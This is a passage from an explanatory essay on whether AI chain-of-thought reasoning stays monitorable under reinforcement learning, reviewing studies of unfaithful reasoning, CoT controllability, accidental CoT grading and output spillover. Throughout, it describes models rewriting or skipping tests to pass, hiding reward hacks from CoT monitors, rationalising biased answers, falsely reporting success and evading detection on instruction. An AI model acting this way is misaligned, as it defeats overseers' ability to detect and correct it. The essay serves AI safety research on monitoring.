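|---|---|
| Practice in answering directly, on easy problems only | How much of any gain is only familiarity with the format |
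| The same practice, then outcome RL with no length penalty | The effect of reasoning RL itself |
| The same practice, then outcome RL with a length penalty | The added effect of pressure to skip steps |
| Gradual removal of the written steps | How much the model could learn to do silently if someone tried |

Practice in answering directly matters because the format can distort the comparison in either direction. A base model may ignore an instruction to answer at once, making its pre-RL score too low. A model just trained with RL may do badly without its usual preamble, which could be what happened to the loan officer. Every copy should get a short refresher in answering directly just before each test.

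The problems should be randomly generated to avoid contamination, and some should be unlike anything in the RL training. If the model improved only on the kinds of problems it had trained on, that would mean particular reasoning habits had moved into the forward pass. A gain on unfamiliar problems would mean the forward pass had become stronger in general, which would count much more heavily against the commenter's argument.

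Scores without CoT could miss part of the change. A model might learn to write only every third step and do the others silently, yet fail when it can write nothing. Deng and colleagues saw something like this with 11-digit multiplication. GPT-2 Small never learned to do it without any written steps, but it was still right more than 70% of the time when some of the steps were removed. The experiment should therefore also record the fewest tokens each copy needs to solve a given problem.

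To include the delayed effect, the developer would train two more base models on the RL-trained copy's text, one on the text with its reasoning and one on the text with the reasoning removed, and compare their scores without chain-of-thought.

Academic groups could run most of this on small open models, but only the large developers have copies of leading models saved during training. Redwood Research proposes that these developers show outside experts the unredacted results of their monitorability experiments, and that those experts run their own tests of how monitorability varies with training methods and architectures, for example every six months.

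## Which route gives reasoning that can be believed?

A readable CoT is of little use to an overseer if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Training on reasoning therefore looks safer only if the CoT stays informative under outcome reward. Prompted CoTs are a weak baseline, because researchers found serious faults in them before reasoning RL became common.

### What prompted models left out

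In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted a bias in the prompt and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. In one version, the user suggested an answer. In another, the correct option in every worked example was (A). TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* illustrates the second bias with a question about the capital of Australia. If Sydney is option A, the model may choose it and justify the choice by the city's fame, without mentioning the pattern in the examples.

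The researchers also asked the questions without the bias, so they could measure how much it changed the answers. The bias lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported the biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's final answer depends on its CoT. They cut the CoT off partway, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, and checked whether the answer changed. The results varied widely between tasks. Having a CoT changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of eight multiple-choice tests, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Filling the space with dots instead of reasoning did not improve accuracy, so the benefit came from the words and not just from the extra forward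 passes.

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. It may need its written steps to solve an algebra problem and still not mention in them that it favoured the answer the user suggested. TecnoAndroid retells a thought experiment from Bar-Ilan University that shows how this can happen. Someone works on a problem at a blackboard but loses their memory every ten seconds, and can write only one word before each loss. The words help the person reach the solution, but they don't record the thinking done in the ten seconds before each one was written.

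Smaller models often reasoned more faithfully by the same kind of measurement, because larger models more often gave the same answer with and without a CoT. This is a problem for the prompting route if it needs a stronger base model, since that model may rely less on the reasoning it writes.

### Hints given to reasoning models

Anthropic repeated the hint test in April 2025 on two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and false metadata that contained the answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude mentioned it in the CoT 25% of the time and R1 39%. The rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1 on a more worrying group of hints, which included a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system and could see the answer there.

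These rates are low, but prompted models seem to do worse. James Chua and Owain Evans ran a similar test on both kinds of model in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). The reasoning models were far more likely than ordinary models such as GPT-4o to mention the cue that had influenced them. The two groups differ in more than training, since reasoning models also write much more and so have more room to mention a cue. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic found that CoTs that left the hint out were on average substantially longer than those that included it. The extra text was often an argument for the hinted answer.

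Anthropic also followed one model through training, which comes closer to isolating the effect of RL. It rewarded an early snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for correct answers to hard math and coding problems, and periodically tested how often the model mentioned hints. That rate rose by a relative 63% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 41% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, before levelling off at 28% and 20% respectively. If those gains were measured up to the plateau, the model started at roughly 17% and 14%.

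Outcome RL therefore made the reasoning more faithful on this test, though it remained unfaithful most of the time. The plateau makes sense because outcome reward favours a sentence only if it helps the model reach the answer. Writing "the professor thinks it is A" doesn't help a model that has already read the professor's remark in the prompt. Once the model uses the CoT to work through the mathematics, outcome reward does not push the model to make the CoT more complete.

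In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for picking wrong answers that a hint pointed to. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The model learned to exploit the hint in over 99% of cases, yet in more than half of the test environments it mentioned the hack less than 2% of the time. For example, when asked which food increases the risk of cancer, it wrote a long argument for fish because the hint pointed to it. As with the loan officer, the rule was simple enough to apply in the forward pass, so mentioning it earned no extra reward.

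Such a CoT is unfaithful, but a monitor might still learn something from it. Anthropic describes the model abruptly switching from the correct option to the hinted one without giving a reason. A reader who saw such unexplained switches on many questions would have grounds for suspicion, even though none of the CoTs mentioned relying on the hint.

### When the model needs its chain of thought

Anthropic acknowledged that its questions weren't hard enough to require a CoT. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this the main point of their reply to pessimistic results, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish a CoT that rationalises an answer the model could have given anyway from a CoT that carries out the computation. A monitor should see the steps a computation depends on because the model can't leave them out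 of the CoT, whereas it can leave anything out of a rationalisation.

Suppose the hint gives the answer as a puzzle, such as "the letter whose place in the alphabet is the remainder when 7,417 is divided by 7". A model that can't do the division silently has to write it out before it can choose D, so the monitor can detect where the answer came from. The incentive to use the hint is the same as before, but using it now requires intermediate steps.

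This need depends on how much reasoning the hidden behaviour takes, not on how hard the question is. Anthropic's finding that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions therefore doesn't contradict the argument, because a plain hint is just as easy to follow when the question is hard, and it saves the model more effort. Lying about finished work also takes almost no reasoning. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues gave models tasks whose tools had failed or whose key information was missing, and checked whether they admitted it. Some models falsely reported success, and in a number of those cases the monitor found no sign of this in the CoT. Among the tests that score a visible outcome, this was the only one where the researchers found real misses. In the others, the apparent misses seemed to come from wrong labels.

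The protection also depends on the model. A small model may need written steps to divide 7,417 by 7, while GPT-6 Astra may not. As models become able to do more within a forward pass, more kinds of misbehaviour become possible without a CoT, whichever route the developer took.

### Monitorability over the course of RL

Guan and colleagues used a second model as the monitor and measured monitorability with three kinds of test. Intervention tests add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the addition influenced the answer. Process tests use mathematics and physics problems with only a few possible solution paths, and check whether the monitor can find one of those paths in the CoT. Outcome-property tests use situations where a program or grader can establish what the model did. For instance, if all the tests pass on an impossible programming task,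 the model must have cheated.

Their metric is called g-mean². It multiplies the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases that the monitor flags, by the true negative rate (TNR), the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest work scores 0.76. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Accuracy would be a poor substitute because a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate when a model cheats on only 1% of tasks.

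Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers a hint caused. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the hinted option 25% of the time by guessing and 85% of the time with the hint. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the matching answers. A monitor that flags at least 71% of the matching answers gets full marks for sensitivity, and one that flags half that share gets half marks. The hint actually caused 94% of the matching answers in this example, so the scoring is lenient when a model often picks the hinted option by luck.

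Guan and colleagues applied the tests to checkpoints from two of OpenAI's large RL runs, early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, average monitorability rose considerably early in training and then stayed roughly level, apart from a notable dip midway through the Codex Max run. They conclude that RL did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale of the time, but note that two runs are limited evidence.

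Monitorability mostly rose and fell with the length of the CoT. So the early improvement may have come from the model writing more, and prompting the same model to write more might have produced part of it. During the o3 run, scores fell on three simpler tests. On two, the model had begun to think more briefly. On the third, which tests whether a model deliberately underperforms, the model had nearly stopped doing so, and the metric was therefore measuring mostly noise.

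Anthropic's finding that unfaithful CoTs were longer doesn't necessarily contradict this relation between length and monitorability, because the two comparisons differ. Guan and colleagues varied how much reasoning effort a model used, while Anthropic compared faithful and unfaithful CoTs from models answering its hinted questions. More effort can make models more open on average even if they give the longest explanations for answers that need defending. The relation also means developers can increase monitorability by using more computing power, though the amount needed depends on the model.

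### What the model practises on

The early rise has acquired the name "free gift", because developers get it without asking for it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how general it is. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with GRPO for 800 steps. The reward covered only correctness and format. Each copy practised on a different kind of problem, and the researchers then measured g-mean², mainly with hint tests. The table gives the changes averaged over both models and several test subjects:

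| Training problems | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types together | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Instruction-following problems ask for an answer that meets stated constraints, which a program can check. They helped even late in training. Xiong and colleagues took models trained for 600 steps on everything else and trained them for another 600 on instruction following. Qwen3-4B's peak score was 0.639, against 0.542 for the version trained without instruction following. The smaller model's peak scores were 0.566 and 0.420. However, the versions with the extra stage were trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800, so some of the difference may come from longer training.

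The table's way of counting gains also exaggerates how early the improvement comes. The first column compares the best reading from the first 300 steps with the starting value. Since every reading contains some noise, the best of several would usually beat the start even if nothing had changed. The second column measures later progress from that inflated peak, which makes the progress look too small. The ranking of the training problems is more trustworthy than the split between early and late gains, though individual models can be exceptions. For example, training Qwen3-4B on science made it slightly less monitorable on science and much less monitorable on code.

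Performance and monitorability were weakly correlated, and the correlation was positive for some models and subjects and negative for others. Allowing longer responses during training could raise performance but limit the gain in monitorability, and training on very hard problems hardly improved monitorability.

The changes inside the models matter more for trust. As monitorability rose, the models' responses became less varied. Their attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one, shifted toward the prompt, both while thinking and while answering. When answering, they also often attended less to their own CoT. The shift toward the prompt would explain why they mentioned hints more often, since a model that attends more to the prompt will tend to restate what it contains. It also means that a CoT can become more informative about the hint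 without the answer depending more on the CoT.

Neither study compares a plain prompted model with the same model after RL. Xiong and colleagues' two models had already learned to write long CoTs before the experiment. Even so, the evidence up to early 2026 consistently suggested that prompted CoTs left out most of what influenced them, and that outcome RL usually made them somewhat more revealing, or at least no less so.

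### Reasoning that becomes hard to read

Even an honest CoT doesn't help a reader who can't follow it. Prompted models rarely have this problem because they write like the text they were trained on. RL removes the pressure to write that way, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese was an early sign that the reasoning can then become hard to follow.

Arun Jose compared 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Most wrote passages that neither people nor AI monitors could understand, then gave a readable answer. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions, where an overseer would most want to follow it.

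Jose's evidence on whether the models need these passages is mixed. When he made a model answer using only the legible parts of its CoT, accuracy fell by 53%. That suggests the illegible text contributed to the answers, though cutting it also left the model with a disjointed CoT unlike its training data, which could itself lower accuracy. When he sampled many CoTs for the same question, the less legible ones were no more likely to end in a right answer. One would expect illegible text to help if it were a more efficient private language, so some of it may be vestigial.

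Guan and colleagues argue that their metric already accounts for this problem, because the score drops if odd wording hides something the monitor needs, just as it would if a model reasoned in French and the monitor knew no French. By that standard, any odd language from OpenAI's two RL runs did little harm on average. Much of the unusual style in OpenAI's models is just clipped phrasing. In an example OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 begins a physics problem with "We need answer multiple choice", which is ungrammatical but clear.

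### Can the model choose what to write?

Hint tests show what a model leaves out of its CoT when nobody has asked it to hide anything. A model that could control its CoT might hide far more, so researchers also measure controllability. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a test that pairs more than 13,000 benchmark tasks with instructions about the CoT, such as adding a given word to each sentence.

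Thirteen models from several developers complied with the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 among them. The models often noted in the CoT that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly.

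The same models follow such instructions much better in their final output. According to the paper behind OpenAI's post, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 61.9% of the time when the instruction applied to its final output and 2.7% when it applied to its CoT. A prompted model writes its reasoning in the output, where it has learned to adjust its style on request, so its CoT is probably easy to control. Reasoning RL produces a separate kind of text, in which these models hardly ever followed such instructions.

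The researchers also tested checkpoints from an RL run that trained OLMo-3-7B, an open model, only on mathematics. The model's controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during the run. Larger models were somewhat more controllable than small ones, though the effect tapered off at larger sizes, and longer reasoning made all of them less controllable.

CoT length could account for much of the OLMo result. A model that follows a style rule in 98% of its sentences has a 67% chance of keeping to the rule through 20 sentences, but only a 13% chance through 100. RL tends to lengthen a CoT, so the score can fall without any change in the model's ability to follow the rule in each sentence. The difficulty of keeping to a rule over a long CoT still protects a monitor, as long as the model needs the length. That protection would disappear if the model learned to solve the same problems in fewer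 words.

### The reversal at GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI therefore compares its newer models at equal length. Among CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied with the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Some distortion remains, because obeying a rule such as alternating capitals breaks words into more tokens and can move a CoT into a longer band. But Astra led on all eight types of instruction and all three sets of questions, so this effect can't be the main reason for its lead.

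In one example, OpenAI asked models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 and Sol discussed the odd instruction and then named a candidate in their reasoning. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and answered correctly. Recalling a name takes no written steps, so Astra could use its CoT to write about something else. Models that depend less on their CoT to reach an answer can do this more freely, which probably explains part of the correlation that OpenAI reports between controllability and no-CoT capability.

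Astra's reasoning was also less informative when nobody asked the model to control it. On an expanded version of Guan and colleagues' test suite, a monitor that read only the CoT did worse on Astra than on Sol at most CoT lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter CoTs, some of which were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

Unfaithful reasoning persisted on two tests. In one, the model must make a diagnosis from case notes to which the patient's own opinion has been added. Astra's diagnoses shifted towards the patient's opinion, while its CoT gave what looked like an independent medical argument. Turpin and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2023, but Astra had been trained extensively with RL to reason. Astra probably wasn't concealing the influence deliberately, because its final answers on the same test mentioned the patient's opinion more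 often than Sol's did. When OpenAI instructed the models to avoid detection, Astra did so better than Sol, but OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide a calculation it needs inside unrelated text.

The most troubling detail for comparing the routes is OpenAI's report that Astra's controllability rose during RL, unlike that of its previous models. In the OLMo run, controllability fell.

OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It has found accidental grading of the CoT in the training of some earlier models, but it is fairly confident that no significant direct grading was involved here, and quite confident that architectural changes don't explain the difference. That leaves the correlation between controllability and no-CoT capability, which fits the difference between models better than the rise within one run. Most of the evidence suggests that RL does little to improve no-CoT capability,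 and if so, that capability can't explain why controllability kept rising during RL. If Astra's no-CoT capability did rise during the run, the claim that RL leaves the forward pass largely unchanged would need revising.

The contents of the training may matter more. OLMo was trained only on mathematics, where following instructions about style earns no reward. Commercial models are also trained to follow instructions, and that skill could spread from the answer to the CoT. If so, the instruction-following training problems that made Xiong and colleagues' models more monitorable could also make a model better at changing its reasoning on request. Their g-mean² scores would not show this, because those tests didn't include instructions to change how the model reasoned. Running CoT-Control on the same checkpoints could test this.

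OpenAI's lifecycle study links controllability to model-generated data as well as to RL. A model like GPT-5 was exposed to long CoTs mainly during its own RL training. When developers include text from reasoning models in the next base model's training data, that model learns to write CoTs as one more kind of document whose style it can change, like emails and essays, which could explain the link. Recent web text also contains a good deal of discussion about how AI companies monitor reasoning.

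If controllability spreads this way, the two routes are no longer separate. A base model trained on such data would already have some of the same control over its CoT, whether a developer only prompted it or carefully trained it with RL.

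## What happens when a grader judges the reasoning or the output?

Outcome reward reinforces a CoT regardless of what it says. The commenter who argued for training on reasoning wanted to keep it that way, because a safety reward on the CoT could teach the model to hide things. But if a program can detect from the CoT that a model is about to cheat, lowering the reward each time looks to developers like an easy way to stop the cheating.

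### How much a monitor can catch

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, describe how OpenAI used such a program while training what was then its most advanced reasoning model. The agent had to add features to software until all the unit tests passed. (A unit test is a short program that checks one part of the software.) During training it found two hacks that worked in nearly every task. In one, it ended the program early, so that the remaining tests never ran. In the other, it raised a signal that makes the testing software skip a test. Both hacks leave a recognisable string in the code, so the researchers could count them afterwards and see how many the monitor had caught. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, with a prompt telling it to look for cheating:

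| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks together | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and CoT | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision here is the share of warnings that concerned one of these two hacks. The true figure is probably higher, because the monitor also caught hacks that worked only on particular tasks. For example, the agent decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution and wrote its own version of a software library to replace that library's checking functions.

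OpenAI's staff fixed the bugs behind the two common hacks, and the hacking rate fell sharply. But fixing tasks one by one is slow, while a monitor in the reward function would apply to every attempt.

### Two ways to satisfy a penalty

Suppose an agent has been writing "this is hard, so I'll edit the test" in its CoT and then editing the test. It is now trained with a reward of 1 if all tests pass and a monitor finds nothing wrong in its CoT, and 0 otherwise, so this behavior gets 0. The agent can get a reward of 1 by solving the task properly, or by editing the test and leaving that sentence out. Both attempts get the same reward because the tests pass and the CoT looks clean.

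What the agent learns depends on which approach succeeds more often. Some invented average rewards:

| Approach | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the task honestly | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Cheat and mention it in the CoT | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cheat without mentioning it | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The penalty pushes the agent towards honest work on the easy task, but towards cheating without saying so on the hard one. This is because the agent lacks the skill to solve the hard task, while leaving out a sentence takes hardly any skill.

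Silent cheating can also grow while the training appears to be working. Here are two invented groups of eight attempts at the same hard task, one from early in training and one from later, with advantages calculated as in GRPO:

| | Early group | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and mentions it (reward 0) | 5 attempts | 1 attempt |
| Cheats silently (reward 1) | 1 attempt | 4 attempts |
| Works honestly and succeeds (reward 1) | 1 attempt | 1 attempt |
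| Works honestly and fails (reward 0) | 1 attempt | 2 attempts |
| Advantage of each rewarded attempt | +1.73 | +0.77 |
| Advantage of each unrewarded attempt | −0.58 | −1.29 |
| Total push on cheating | −1.15 | +1.81 |
| Total push on honest work | +1.15 | −1.81 |

In the early group the monitor flags most of the cheating, so the update makes cheating rarer and honest work more common. But the one silent cheat receives the same +1.73 as the one honest success, and the agent can repeat the cheat more easily. Once silent cheating has spread, the same reward function pushes the agent away from honest work.

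The penalty may still have some lasting benefit. Baker and colleagues explain that an agent that has just written "let me try to skip some of the unit tests" is more likely to skip them, because that is the natural continuation. Removing the sentence removes one cause of the cheating, but it doesn't help when the agent can choose the hack inside a forward pass.

### The penalty in practice

Baker and colleagues tested this on a less advanced agent in similar coding tasks. They prompted the agent not to edit the tests or the testing software, but nothing prevented it from doing so. A solution counted as cheating if it passed all the tests as the agent left them but failed at least one after the researchers undid the agent's edits. GPT-4o was again the monitor, but this time it read only the CoT.

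With a reward for passing the tests and no penalty, the agent cheated more and more as training went on. It cheated openly, and halfway through training the monitor caught almost all of the cheating.

Another agent was rewarded only if it passed the tests without setting off the monitor. Throughout training, it wrote more honest solutions than the baseline agent and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor detected fell to nearly zero. In a typical case, the agent considered a few possible fixes in its CoT, listed files to check, and then rewrote a test to always pass. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking.

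Less cheating is a poor trade if the remainder is invisible. Suppose the baseline agent cheats on 60% of tasks and the monitor catches 95% of it, while the penalised agent cheats on 30% and the monitor catches 2%. Undetected cheating then rises from 3% of tasks to 29%, though anyone who relied on the monitor would think the problem had almost gone away. (These figures are invented, since the paper shows its results as curves.)

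The researchers also used the monitor as a filter, sampling up to 32 solutions per task and accepting the first one it didn't flag. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more honest solutions than the filtered baseline agent, with no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating rose quickly among the penalised agent's accepted solutions but stayed low among the filtered baseline agent's. By the middle of training, however, the baseline agent often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts, though a developer can at least see that kind of failure.

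The same monitor does less damage as a filter than in RL because filtering doesn't change the model. Any silent cheats that get through have the same ratio to honest solutions as in the model's unfiltered outputs. In RL, rewarding a silent cheat makes the model more likely to produce another.

To stop training before the obfuscation starts, a developer needs a separate measure of cheating. Baker and colleagues had one and could have stopped in time, but most developers don't have one for most tasks. A developer who could reliably detect every cheat could withhold the reward for it directly, without penalizing the CoT.

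The agent in this experiment cheated crudely, by editing the tests, and a monitor that also read its actions would have caught it. More elaborate hacks may require written planning that a monitor can read, but GPT-6 Astra's results without a CoT suggest that this protection is already weakening.

### Google's figures

Google published data on the same effect in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which accompanied its new leading model. Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. To estimate the effect of training on the CoT, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% at the start of the run to about 36.4% at the end. Features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common in relative terms,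 while hacking-related words became 61% less frequent.

If those features track the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The number of hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention fell by only a tenth. Hacking-related words fell by 61%, so the model probably also became less explicit about the hacks it still mentioned. A simple word count would therefore have overstated how many hacks the model had stopped mentioning.

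In a comparable run after Google hid the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is the best evidence that the pressure on the CoT caused the change, since hacking tends to increase during RL anyway, as it did in OpenAI's baseline. The comparison is weaker evidence that visible thoughts caused the 26% rise, because an agent that finds a loophole will use it more under either reward.

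The effect was much milder than in OpenAI's experiment, perhaps because the run was small or because the reward depended less on what the CoT contained. The model still mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks. But the effect was in the same direction, and it appeared in another company's own training.

According to a quote in thezvi's post on the report, Google avoids both training directly against its monitors and using their output as a training signal. It does use their warnings to find and repair faulty training environments.

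That practice can put a weaker pressure on the CoT, as Baker and colleagues noticed in their own work. Suppose a model has found 100 loopholes and mentions 95 of them in its CoT. If staff fix those 95, later training can reinforce only the five that the model exploits without mentioning them. The researchers had found no evidence of this happening, and leaving known loopholes open would be worse. But developers who act on what their monitors find can't keep those monitors entirely separate from training.

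### Reward code that read the CoT by accident

Developers of several released models accidentally exposed the models' CoTs to reward code. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some graders used to train recent models could read the CoT. A grader here is a language model that scores a record of what the trained model did, and the score feeds into the reward. OpenAI found the problem after it built a system to detect CoT grading automatically and ran it on past training runs.

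OpenAI gave an early draft of the disclosure to outside reviewers, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the evidence. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI could not detect a difference in the grader's scores from seeing the CoT, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on the monitorability score.

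The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely, and wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about effects too small or too rare for these checks to detect.

OpenAI's check on the grader had limited precision. It found that graders that could see the CoT agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. If the prompt differences alone make two graders disagree on 3% of attempts, the check would miss a 1% effect from seeing the CoT.

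A 1% effect could matter because these training runs are so large. The reviewer roughly guesses that RL for GPT-5.4 Thinking involved ten trillion tokens. If so, the affected attempts contained 150 billion tokens, and if the CoT swayed the grader in 1% of those attempts, it influenced the reward on 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more RL than most of the research on obfuscation has used, and the model is more capable than the ones in that research.

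The monitorability score could also miss a narrow change, such as the loss of a remark that the model rarely made. OpenAI developed this score, called g-mean², for its study of monitorability during RL. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released code for calculating it and most of the test datasets.

The reviewer's main example is a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and gets a lower score each time. Since the grader scored 1.5% of all attempts, this would happen in about 15 attempts per million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire without losing it, while the rest of its CoT stayed the same. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed remarks of this kind. OpenAI's staff said they considered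 the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

Even then, the CoT would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, because the penalty would have affected what the model said about its goals but not how it planned its actions. The greater loss would be early warning, since developers might release a misaligned model without knowing it and then use its output to train the next one.

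OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded CoTs. All but one of them graded more samples than had been graded in training any of the released models, and most of the CoT properties the researchers examined did not change. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But different properties may change at different speeds, and Redwood asks for similar experiments on rare statements about misaligned aims.

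Anthropic has accidentally exposed CoTs to the reward function more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. During the training of Claude Mythos, a technical error exposed about 8% of the CoTs. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's CoTs, mostly near the end of training, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after finding it. It also lists a case involving Claude Opus 4.

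AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic was unsure how large the effect was but acknowledged that the exposure may have affected how well Mythos reasons opaquely and keeps secrets.

The damage depends on how much the CoT changes the reward, and in which direction, so the 8% and 1.5% figures don't show that Anthropic's error was five times as harmful. Reward code can have access to a CoT and ignore it, for example if it only compares the final number with the right answer. OpenAI's checks at least put a rough upper limit on the text's effect on reward for its own grader.

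These cases also make it harder to interpret released models. When a reasoning model leaves something out of its CoT, researchers can't assume that outcome reward alone produced the omission.

### Spillover from the output

Companies could prevent accidental grading of the CoT by hiding it from every grader, but a penalty on the output can still change the CoT. Drori and colleagues call this spillover and identify two mechanisms for it in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026).

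Both mechanisms follow from the gradient for outcome reward. Let the reward be $R(y) = T(y) - P(y)$, where $T$ rewards success at the task and $P$ is a penalty for something undesirable in the output $y$. The penalty contributes this to the gradient:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,P(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c|x) \;+\; P(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y|x,c)\,\big]$$

The left term makes a CoT less likely if a penalised output tends to follow it. Suppose a model solves a task by reading the answer in a file, and the penalty is 1 whenever the output mentions the file. The output mentions the file 40% of the time after a CoT that mentions it, and 5% of the time after a CoT that doesn't. If the model always earns a reward of 1 for the right answer, the average rewards after the penalty are 0.60 and 0.95, so training favours the CoT that leaves the file out, even though no grader has read either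 CoT. The paper calls this conditional spillover, because the output is conditioned on the text before it.

The right-hand term is meant to change only the output. But the same weights $\theta$ produce both the CoT and the output, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to make its CoT look safe too. This effect, called parametric spillover, would occur even if the CoT had no influence on whether the output broke the rule.

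The researchers tested small models from Alibaba's Qwen family on tasks that a model could complete only by using a source it must not mention. In one, the model had to submit the answer to a puzzle by running a script. The correct answer was random and stored in the script, so the model had to look there. In another, the answer to a question was random, but the prompt contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The penalty applied to outputs that mentioned the script or the hint.

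The models kept submitting the right answers, so they must still have been using the script and the hint. But their CoTs mentioned the script less often and the hint much less often.

In a third test, a model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalised if its output contained the expanded derivative. The expanded form disappeared from the CoT as well. The researchers accept that this is not an example of obfuscation, because the model had found another way to do the calculation rather than hiding a step. The penalty still had a large effect on the CoT, even though it applied only to the output.

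The models in these results could leave out the affected remarks without losing accuracy, so the results don't show that spillover can remove steps a model needs. Spillover could still affect leading models considerably, because developers train them heavily to give harmless and polite answers. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that spillover affects the monitorability of OpenAI's models more than the accidental grading did, and says the same of training on earlier models' outputs.

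Spillover narrows the difference between the two routes. A prompted chat model's reasoning is part of its output, so training pushes both to look good. A reasoning model writes its CoT separately, but some of that pressure still affects the CoT through shared weights (the parametric mechanism) and through the link between CoT and answer (the conditional mechanism). The commenter's proposal to have a separate model write the final output would block only the parametric mechanism.

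Parts of training unrelated to safety can put pressure on a CoT. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced reward-hacking experiments on open models, with no grader reading the reasoning. When training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself, the models learned to hack while writing in their CoTs that they were solving the problem.

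The form of the penalty suggests why. For each token, it charges the model in proportion to

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(\text{token})}{p_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference copy gives to the same token, and it normally covers the CoT as well as the answer. The reference copy had not learned to hack, so it would seldom write "I'll make the tests pass without solving this". If it would write that sentence once in 1,000 times and the trained model writes it half the time, the logarithm of the ratio is about 6.2, and the model pays for it whenever it is honest. An ordinary-looking attempt at the problem costs little. The model has to pay for the unusual action if it wants the reward, but it can avoid paying for the unusual explanation.

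### When two rewards conflict

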